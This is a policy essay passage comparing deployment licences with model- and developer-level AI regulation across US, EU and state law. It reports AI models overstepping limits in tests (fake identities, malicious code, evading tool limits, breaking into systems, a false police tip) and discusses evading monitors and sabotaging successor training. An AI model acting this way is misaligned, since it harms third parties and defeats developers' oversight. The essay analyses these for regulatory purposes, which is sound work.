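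Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that the UK government's AI Security Institute recorded 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic and OpenAI models during cyber testing. These included attempts to create fake online identities and to insert malicious code into an open-source project.

On 9 October, Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) described a milder group of cases, some of them on US government websites. Claude had exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around restrictions on data that required payment or an access token, and used link-shortening services to evade limits in its tool for fetching web pages.

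On 18 July, Claude Haiku 4.5 was inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages when it submitted a form on a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. It wrote that it recalled seeing someone who matched the description near the scene. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) explains that the page contained no description of a suspect. Anthropic had instructed the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited it from submitting forms.

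The police system flagged the tip as spam, so no detective spent time on it. The department still called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable.

Anthropic judged that the cases in its October report had "minimal real-world impact", and nothing published so far contradicts that. The cases don't show that a stronger model would do something worse, or that any model was pursuing a plan of its own. The Philadelphia case involved Haiku 4.5, a small model that had already been on public sale for months, so a regulator could have licensed every public deployment of it and still not have covered this test.

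### How current laws treat internal use

California's SB 53, a 2025 law on frontier models, defines deployment as making a model available to a third party and excludes access given mainly for developing or evaluating the model. A developer therefore doesn't have to publish the law's transparency report on a model that only its own staff use.

But the law does require the largest developers to publish a framework that explains, among other things, how they assess and manage catastrophic risks from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send summaries of any such assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that they choose. These requirements give the state some information about models like Model 2, but no power to approve or limit their internal use. Each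 developer also largely chooses its own methods for assessing and managing the risks.

The law's duty to report incidents would probably not have applied in Philadelphia. It covers incidents such as deaths or injuries from loss of control of a model, and harm from a catastrophic risk. It also covers a model deceiving its developer to get around controls, if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it. The deception provision could apply to some of the behaviour Mills's sources describe, but a false tip in a spam folder is well below the threshold.

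The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 defined deployment more broadly. It included a developer's own use, except use reasonably necessary for training, developing or evaluating models. That exception would have covered much of the use that concerns Apollo. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act in December 2025 after she and lawmakers agreed on changes that brought it much closer to California's law, including on internal risk. It takes effect in January 2027.

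Duties under the EU's AI Act have two triggers. A company places a model or system on the market when it first supplies that model or system for distribution or use in the EU as part of a commercial activity. It puts a system into service when it supplies the system to a deployer for first use, or uses it itself in the EU, for its intended purpose. The second trigger can therefore cover a company's internal use of an AI system, but the duties for general-purpose models depend on placing the model on the market.

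If the company in the running example used its unreleased model to rank job applicants at an office in Dublin, it would be putting a system into service for a purpose on the Act's high-risk list. Oddly, using the same model to design a successor would not count as a high-risk use, because the list doesn't include AI research. The Act also excludes research, testing and development done before a model or system reaches the market or enters service.

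Under one of the Act's recitals, which are explanatory passages that help courts interpret it, a model counts as placed on the market when its provider builds it into a system that the provider sells or puts into service. The exception is a model used for purely internal processes that aren't essential to a product or service for others and don't affect people's rights. A lawyer could argue that a model which writes most of the code for a product sold in Europe is essential to that product. But the recital is a weak basis for regulating research in San Francisco, and *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* seems right to say that legal duties still begin mainly at external release.

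### Internal use as one more declared use

An obvious fix is to require a licence for internal use as well. The company's declaration for a newly trained model might look like this example, which uses invented figures.

| Part | Declared limit |
|---|---|
| Model | The version saved on 1 March, and no later version |
| Permitted tasks | Write and test code, analyse results, run experiments on models trained with at most 1% as much compute |
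| Outside the declaration | Training a successor, or changing the model's own weights, safeguards or monitoring |
| Network access | Read-only access to 50 approved websites, through a gateway that the model cannot change |
| Compute | At most 5% of the company's chips, and no single job longer than a day |
| Human approval | A named researcher approves each experiment, and a second person approves any change to shared code |
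| Monitoring | Software blocks attempts to leave the test environment, ends the task and alerts a person |
| Incident reports | To the regulator and anyone affected, within 72 hours of discovery |
| Stopping | Staff can shut down every copy within ten minutes, and rehearse this each month |

Several of these limits would be useful. Read-only access, if the gateway enforced it, would have stopped the Philadelphia tip, because the model could not have submitted any form. The monitoring condition follows a measure Anthropic has already adopted. *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a classifier that detects when a model aggressively probes its test environment or unexpectedly gets internet access, and blocks the action before it happens.

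The permitted tasks are much harder to specify. A hospital can describe its work in advance because it wants the same kind of draft 400 times a day, but researchers want to try things that nobody has tried. If the company has 1,000 researchers who each start two experiments a month, and 5% of those experiments fall outside the declaration, the regulator would receive 100 amendment requests a month from one company. The company would soon ask for permission to do "AI research and development", which would exclude almost nothing.

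The ban on training a successor excludes the most worrying use, but that is also the use the company most wants. Staff could comply with the ban and still have the model fix bugs in the training software, choose the training data or design the tests for the next model. At some point these tasks add up to training a successor, but an inspector would have trouble saying when.

A more basic problem with the limit on versions is that somebody has to run a new model before anyone can know what limits it needs. Training also involves running the model. In reinforcement learning, a model repeatedly attempts tasks, and software adjusts its weights to make successful behaviour more likely, so the model may be writing and executing code long before there is a finished version to declare. If the company saved a new version every day for 90 days, and each review took one examiner ten working days, reviewing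 them all would take one examiner about four years. Waiting for the reviews would also delay safety tests, which require running the model too.

A regulator could treat a new model much like an experimental aircraft, letting the company run it in an isolated environment with little compute and loosening those limits as test results came in. This is sensible, but it depends on the isolation working. In the four cybersecurity incidents, if the company had declared that the model had no network access, the declaration would have been false and nobody at the company would have known.

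Human approval also becomes weaker as the model does more of the work. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, cites Anthropic's report that its contributors merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021–2024. If the number of reviewers stayed the same, each line would get about an eighth as much attention. A company could meet the condition by having engineers approve code without properly reviewing it.

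Finally, the regulator would know less about this deployment than about any other. The hospital's suppliers, doctors and patients can all report problems independently, but here the developer, operator and user are the same company. That company would write the declaration, keep the logs and decide which events count as incidents. It would also have good reason to keep its permitted tasks secret, since a detailed list of experiments would help competitors.

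### When the effects leave the company

A developer could reply that outsiders have no stake in most of this. If an experimental model deletes the company's own files, the company bears the loss. Other businesses don't need a regulator's permission to use new software in their own offices. On this view, the government should step in only where effects reach other people, and should do so by requiring the developer to contain its models, secure them and report incidents.

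The reply fits the 2026 incidents well. If a company had declared that a small model would try example tasks on random web pages, a regulator would probably have approved it. A general duty to prevent models under test from acting on other people's systems would have covered the Philadelphia tip and the four break-ins without anyone having to foresee the task. It would also apply to Model 2 and to every version saved during training, whether or not the company had declared a use for them.

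A rule that applies only once effects are visible outside the company works less well when those effects take time to appear. Suppose an internal model writes part of the safety training for its successor and, through a mistake or an aim of its own, makes that training worse. This affects no outside system at the time. A year later, the company sells the successor to hospitals and schools, and the fault is in every deployment. The regulator's test of 2,000 past prescriptions would be unlikely to reveal it. The rule would also do nothing about Apollo's worry that a few insiders could gain power, because by the time outsiders noticed, they might be unable to do much about it.

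These cases are a reason to begin oversight before effects appear, but they don't show that licensing a declared use is better than placing a duty on the developer. The danger comes from the company's research as a whole, including how it checks AI-written work and who can see what its strongest models are doing. An inspector who could question staff and examine unreleased models would learn more about this danger than one who compared a log with a list of permitted tasks. METR's assessment shows that this kind of inspection is possible, although a regulator would need a legal right to the access that Anthropic gave METR voluntarily.

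Declared uses still suit routine work inside an AI company. If its finance department wants a model to check invoices, the users, tools and limits are as easy to state as the hospital's, and the work doesn't require access to the training software.

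## Adding duties on the model and its developer

A government could license the hospital's prescribing assistant and also regulate the model inside it and that model's developer. Aviation works roughly like this. In the United States, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) approves an aircraft's design by issuing the manufacturer a type certificate. An airline needs its own certificate, with operations specifications that list the aircraft it may use and the kinds of flying it may do. An airline that buys an approved aircraft doesn't have to prove again that the wings are strong enough. If engineers later find a fault in the design, the FAA can order every American operator of that aircraft to fix it.

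Under a similar scheme for AI, the company in the running example would first get its model approved. The hospital group, school authority and security firm would then name that model in their applications. A specialist agency could test once whether the model can break into computers, and the medicines regulator could then concentrate on doses and doctors.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows why approving operators isn't enough. Two crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both cases, flight-control software repeatedly pushed the nose down because of a false reading from a single sensor. Regulators around the world grounded the aircraft because the fault was in the design and an airline couldn't remove it. The FAA had left much of the certification work to Boeing employees and didn't fully understand the software. An approval for AI models that relied on the developer's own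 tests would have the same weakness.

### Where the comparison with aircraft fails

The FAA can approve an aircraft design because it has standards to measure the design against. Its guidance sets a target probability of about one in a billion per flight hour for failures that would destroy an aircraft. Nobody could show by test flights alone that a design meets this target, because 95% confidence would require about three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for a thousand aircraft flying day and night.

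Engineers calculate the probability from the parts instead. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in ten billion hours. Nobody can yet do this for a general-purpose model, because developers can't divide the weights into parts with known failure rates. The safeguards around the model also don't fail independently, since an attacker can search for a single prompt that defeats them all.

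An aircraft also has a known job, and its certificate comes with limits on weight, speed and altitude. Approval of a general-purpose model would mean only that testers had looked for certain dangerous abilities and either hadn't found them or had judged the safeguards good enough. That finding might no longer hold once the next version came out, whereas aircraft designs stay in service for decades.

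Aircraft are also much easier to ground than models. Each aircraft has a registration number and needs a runway, and stealing one doesn't let the thief make more. Someone who copies a model's weights can make any number of further copies and run them without the regulator's knowledge. Aviation is still a useful guide to dividing the work between regulators, but a model's approval wouldn't justify nearly as much confidence as a type certificate does.

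### Model duties and use rules in Europe

The EU's AI Act similarly has rules on high-risk uses and separate duties for providers of general-purpose models. These providers must document their models and give information to companies that build on them, which would help the hospital's supplier find out what it was buying.

Developers of the most advanced models have further duties. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if it was trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations. The European Commission says developers must notify it when they know they are developing such a model, and must assess and mitigate the model's systemic risks, which are harms large enough to affect society widely. They must also test the model, protect it from theft and report serious incidents.

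The Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce these duties since 2 August 2026. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains that the Office can demand documents, get access to a model to evaluate it, and require corrective measures. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

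The rules on high-risk uses will take longer. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* confirms that an amendment called the AI Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into products that other EU safety laws cover. For sixteen months, the EU can therefore fine a developer for neglecting its model's systemic risks but can't enforce the Act's high-risk rules against a system that uses the model to mark exams. (Other laws, including those on medical devices, still apply.)

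Neither set of rules requires a licence. A developer can release a model without the Commission's permission, and companies assess most high-risk systems themselves. The AI Office therefore depends on learning about problems quickly. Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned from a company blog post that OpenAI models under test had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face. Gao (2026) reports his complaint in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, an article for the Chinese news outlet Yicai.

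The AI Office has since become more active. It sent model providers its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. In November, Uuk's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (2026) reported that the Commission was questioning OpenAI and Anthropic about safety incidents. But the Office may not have enough staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a recommendation of at least 160 staff for supervising general-purpose models by 2030. National governments, which will enforce most of the rules on uses, are also behind. Gao notes that by March only eight had told the Commission which office would be their contact point, though the deadline was the previous August.

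### Published promises in three American states

The frontier AI laws in California, New York and Illinois put most duties on the developer. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) compares the three laws. All apply to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and the heaviest duties apply to those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and address catastrophic risks and how they secure unreleased weights. They must also publish a report with each new model and tell the state about critical safety incidents, within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York and Illinois.

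None of these laws requires developers to get permission before releasing a model or specifies how safe the model must be. Each developer writes its own framework and must then follow it. This gives developers a reason to promise little, because a specific promise is easier to break than a vague one.

The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) nevertheless argues that mandatory transparency is the right starting point, because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus on published safety frameworks, including a similar bill in Michigan. That is probably right about publication, but it doesn't mean legislators agree on what a framework should require.

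Illinois goes further by requiring an annual independent audit from January 2028. Latham & Watkins explains that the developer and auditor may not have a financial interest in each other, and that payment can't depend on the audit's result. The auditor may see unredacted documents, though the developer can forbid note-taking. The audit covers the developer's compliance with the law and the quality of its internal controls, so a developer could pass with a dangerous model if its framework allowed that model.

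The penalties are also small. Illinois can fine a developer up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine a developer up to 3% of annual revenue, which for a company with $20 billion in revenue would be $600 million, or 200 times Illinois's $3 million maximum.

These laws wouldn't replace the hospital's licence. In Illinois, a catastrophic risk involves more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). It must also involve help with weapons, certain crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or a model escaping control. If the prescribing assistant killed one patient a month for five years, 60 people would die in separate incidents, and the law wouldn't count this as a catastrophic risk.

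### Federal approval without a licensing law

On 2 June 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It told agencies to develop classified tests of AI models' cyber abilities, and told the director of the National Security Agency to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which developers could ask whether a model was covered, give the government access for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and help choose those partners. The order says this part does not authorise mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits for new models.

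*Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight*, from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, argues that the order nevertheless builds what a mandatory system would need, a way for the government to measure when a model has become dangerous. An article in Just Security pointed out that compulsory licensing would require authority from Congress, and predicted that courts would immediately block any attempt to impose it without that. Ten days after the order, however, the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict two Anthropic models, and Fable 5 was unavailable for 18 days.

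Next, on 26 June, OpenAI previewed GPT-5.6 for a small group of trusted partners whose names it had shared with the government. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* quotes OpenAI as saying that it did so at the government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, called this "bad news" because the company had planned an open launch. On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad release. Approval took only 12 days, but there were no published criteria for choosing the partners or ending the preview.

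When Trump signed the order, Dean Ball predicted that the voluntary programme would really be involuntary licensing. On 26 June, in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), Ball wrote that events had proved this correct. Ball's main complaint was that nobody knew what a company had to do to get approval. Even the administration, Ball said, didn't seem to know which safety standards would make it comfortable with the broad release of a model as capable as Mythos.

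Critics with different politics agreed. Saif Khan, a former Biden administration adviser, called the system "opaque, almost vibes-based", according to PYMNTS. The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, warns that an administration could secretly give one political party early access to the best models before an election and deny it to the other. There is no evidence that anyone has done this.

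One reasonable reply to Ball is that OpenAI agreed to the government's request, so the result might not count as licensing. But OpenAI had just seen what happened to Anthropic, so its agreement is weak evidence that it was free to refuse. A better reply is that the government may have to act on a new danger before it has written any rules. The Center for American Progress accepts this and wants Congress to allow temporary restrictions, with mandatory disclosure, access to the courts and possibly a congressional override.

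Another reply is that published tests would help developers train their models to pass them. This justifies keeping the test questions secret, as examination boards do, but not the deadlines, the kinds of evidence a company must provide or the appeals process. Ball's criticism is therefore a strong argument against approval without known rules, but a much weaker one against any review before release.

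The voluntary framework has not solved this problem. The administration finalised it in August and reviewed it with companies on 4 August, but didn't publish it. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cites three unnamed people who said that the framework would exempt open-weight models. Those models are less capable than the leading closed ones, so the exemption may not matter much yet. If they caught up, the exemption would be a serious gap, because a company could avoid review by publishing its model's weights, the only kind of release that nobody can reverse.

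In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked the administration to publish the framework so that Congress could use it in drafting a law. On 13 October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that the framework was still unreleased and that it was unclear which models it covered. The administration doesn't appear to have published it since.

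### The White House accord

In late September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with the White House. According to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*, they promised to monitor models' capabilities and alignment, give staff enough authority to oversee them, use outside auditors and have an independent board committee review progress. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but the White House announced no means of enforcement.

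On 3 December, the companies agreed to a timetable. By 31 December, each should form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical controls. By 31 January 2027, they should have minimum standards for those controls, and they will aim to hold a meeting of the board committee. The controls are meant to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", according to the White House, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. They therefore address incidents like those in which models broke into strangers' systems during tests.

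But Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company could meet the December deadline by signing a contract with an auditor who never reports anything.

The accord covers a company's own use of its models, which a deployment licence handles badly. But it is much too weak to rely on, because a company that breaks its promises faces only embarrassment. Duball quotes Alex Pascal of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, who argues that reducing the harms will take legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, described the accord as a start.

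The companies had already disagreed in August about what should come next. *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？* (Gao, 2026) reports that OpenAI wanted a federal standard to replace state laws. Anthropic wanted mandatory testing and wanted the government to have the power to block dangerous models, and it opposed replacing state laws with anything weaker. Google proposed an industry-supported body under federal supervision to verify voluntary audits. Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia opposed early restrictions on models themselves.

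### The case for regulating developers

Ball and Ramakrishnan made a detailed case for developer-level rules in July 2025, about eleven months before Ball criticised the government's informal licensing. They argue that a pill doesn't usually become more dangerous after it leaves the factory because its maker's managers make a bad decision, but a safe bank account can become risky overnight if the bank fails to control its other business. They think a widely used AI service is more like the bank account, because its safety depends on whether the developer keeps monitoring it, fixes jailbreaks and stops a faulty internal model from being used to train other models.

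Rules about individual models would miss some of these risks. A foreign government might steal a secret training method, or an employee might sabotage the systems a developer relies on for safety. A developer could also combine dozens of small models, each below the legal threshold, into one powerful system.

A duty on the developer also removes the need to define what counts as a new model. Developers constantly retrain models, combine them and add software around them, so a rule that applies to each new model would lead to disputes. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead have the company report at regular intervals on major new abilities in anything it is training, storing or running. Between reports, it would also disclose any major decision likely to create a large gain in capability or a serious risk.

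They would not wait for someone to find a dangerous ability before applying the rules, because that would give developers a reason not to look. For example, the rules could cover companies that spend more than $1 billion a year on advanced AI research and development. They leave open what covered companies would have to do, which could range from publishing basic information to undergoing constant inspection of the kind nuclear plants receive.

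Companies might try to avoid these duties by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. This doesn't seem a serious problem, because courts and banking regulators already have ways to treat related companies as one, and there are few frontier developers to watch.

Ball and Ramakrishnan take the objection that dangerous abilities will spread to smaller developers more seriously. If training a model with some dangerous ability costs $1 billion today and the cost falls by two-thirds each year, it will be about $110 million in two years, and companies far below the spending threshold will be able to afford it. Like a compute threshold, a spending threshold is only a proxy for danger, although it may need changing less often. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that the largest developers will still pose distinctive risks, but admit that they have no very good answer for smaller developers. Strict controls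 on who may possess or use powerful models could threaten personal liberty and might not work without international cooperation. They would invest heavily in making critical infrastructure harder to attack.

A regulator also learns very little about particular uses from developer-level rules. Inspectors at the company's headquarters could learn how it tests models and guards the weights, but not whether the hospital's doctors have time to check each draft. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that some rules on uses may be justified. Their argument against relying on deployment licences for frontier risks therefore doesn't rule out licensing the prescribing assistant.

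### Matching rules to risks

The table gives a rough judgement of how well each kind of rule would deal with the main risks.

| Risk | Deployment licence | Model-level rule | Developer-level rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm within the declared use, such as a wrong dose | Strong, because the regulator can test the actual task and require a doctor's approval | Weak, because general tests don't show whether this hospital's drafts are safe | Weak, because the developer doesn't control the hospital's staff or records |
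| Misuse, such as a jailbreak | Partial, because it can restrict users and tools, but an attacker can choose a weaker service | Fairly strong, because tests and safeguards can apply wherever the developer runs the model | Partial, because it can require monitoring and quick repairs, but smaller developers may be exempt |
| Theft of the weights | Weak, unless the applicant holds its own copy | Fairly strong, because security duties can begin in training and last as long as the company keeps the model | Strong, because it can also cover staff vetting, training secrets and models below any threshold |
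| The developer's own use | Weak, because research tasks are hard to declare and versions change constantly | Partial, because it can require tests before wide internal use, but the company may need to run the model to do them | Strong, because inspectors can examine the whole research process and question staff |

A "strong" rating assumes that the regulator has enough legal power and technical staff. A voluntary promise to hire an auditor is also a developer-level measure, but it wouldn't deserve that rating for any of these risks. None of the rules does much about weights that have already been published or stolen.

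### Three possible regimes

Under deployment licences alone, the company could train any model it liked and use it internally without telling anyone, while the hospital, school and security firm would each need permission. A public chatbot would have to declare a purpose like "answering users' questions", which excludes almost nothing. If every deployment needed a licence and the regulator rejected such vague declarations, general chatbots would have to close, although the models behind them would remain legal. If only a list of risky uses needed a licence, the chatbots could stay open, but most of the misuse that people commit through them would also continue.

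Adding security and testing duties would deal with much of this problem. The developer would notify the regulator before a large training run, protect the weights from the start and have independent testers examine the model before its staff used it widely. A public chatbot could then operate without a narrow declaration, if the developer had tested the model and maintained its safeguards. The hospital would still need a licence for prescribing. Inspectors could visit the developer, and each model update would need one set of tests for dangerous abilities instead of a set for each deployment.

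This regime wouldn't exclude today's general models as a class, but a demanding duty could exclude some of them. Suppose the law required RAND's security level SL5, which means protection against the most capable states, for any model that can write working exploits. If one estimate is right that the leading companies are at about SL3, they couldn't legally keep their strongest models until their security improved. A duty to take "reasonable" precautions would probably exclude none of them. Legislators would have to decide how much security each dangerous ability requires, and a regulator would need people who can test for those abilities.

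Requiring the model itself to be bounded would go much further. Developers can't currently meet this requirement for leading general-purpose models, so a regulator that applied it strictly would have to reject essentially all of them, including the one that explains fractions to schoolchildren. AlphaFold and a network that reads cancer scans could pass, and perhaps some small models trained on carefully filtered data could too. The hospital might still get a prescribing assistant, but someone would have to build a specialised model for it.

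Whether general models can meet the requirement depends largely on the evidence the regulator accepts. If a developer may rely on classifiers, restricted access and human checks, some general models could meet it, and the requirement would resemble a deployment licence with testing duties. The requirement excludes general models as a class only if the limits must hold for the model alone, whoever runs it.

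### When exclusion is the purpose

Some campaigners would welcome that exclusion. In their view, a developer who can't say what a system will do should not run it, however useful it is. If the rule stops companies from building ever more general systems, it is working as intended, and those companies can develop narrower tools such as AlphaFold instead.

This view is most persuasive for models stronger than today's public ones. The limits on a deployment work only while the model is too weak to get around them, and if a much more capable model did, the damage might be irreversible. Some employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly have a similar worry and think their strongest internal models are unsafe to release. Licensing each use separately would do little to reduce this risk.

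ControlAI opposes superintelligence but would license the training of other large models, which is less strict than a ban on general models. A person can therefore support a ban on superintelligence without wanting to shut down the school's tutor.

There are several objections to excluding today's models. Millions of people use them, and regulators can manage the ordinary risks of tutoring or drafting letters, though experience with these uses is weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. People already have copies of many general models on their own computers, and developers in other countries might continue their work. A strict rule would remove useful services run by law-abiding companies, but people who ignored it would still have the models they had downloaded.

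It would be more sensible to require demonstrated limits only above some level of capability, such as the ability to carry out most AI research without human help or to defeat developers' containment. Below that level, deployment licences with security and testing duties seem adequate. The level would have to be set well below the abilities people fear most, because a test can easily miss an ability the model has.

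If legislators want to prohibit all general-purpose models, they should say so in the law. Otherwise companies may spend years preparing safety cases that can't succeed, or a regulator under pressure may start accepting bad ones.
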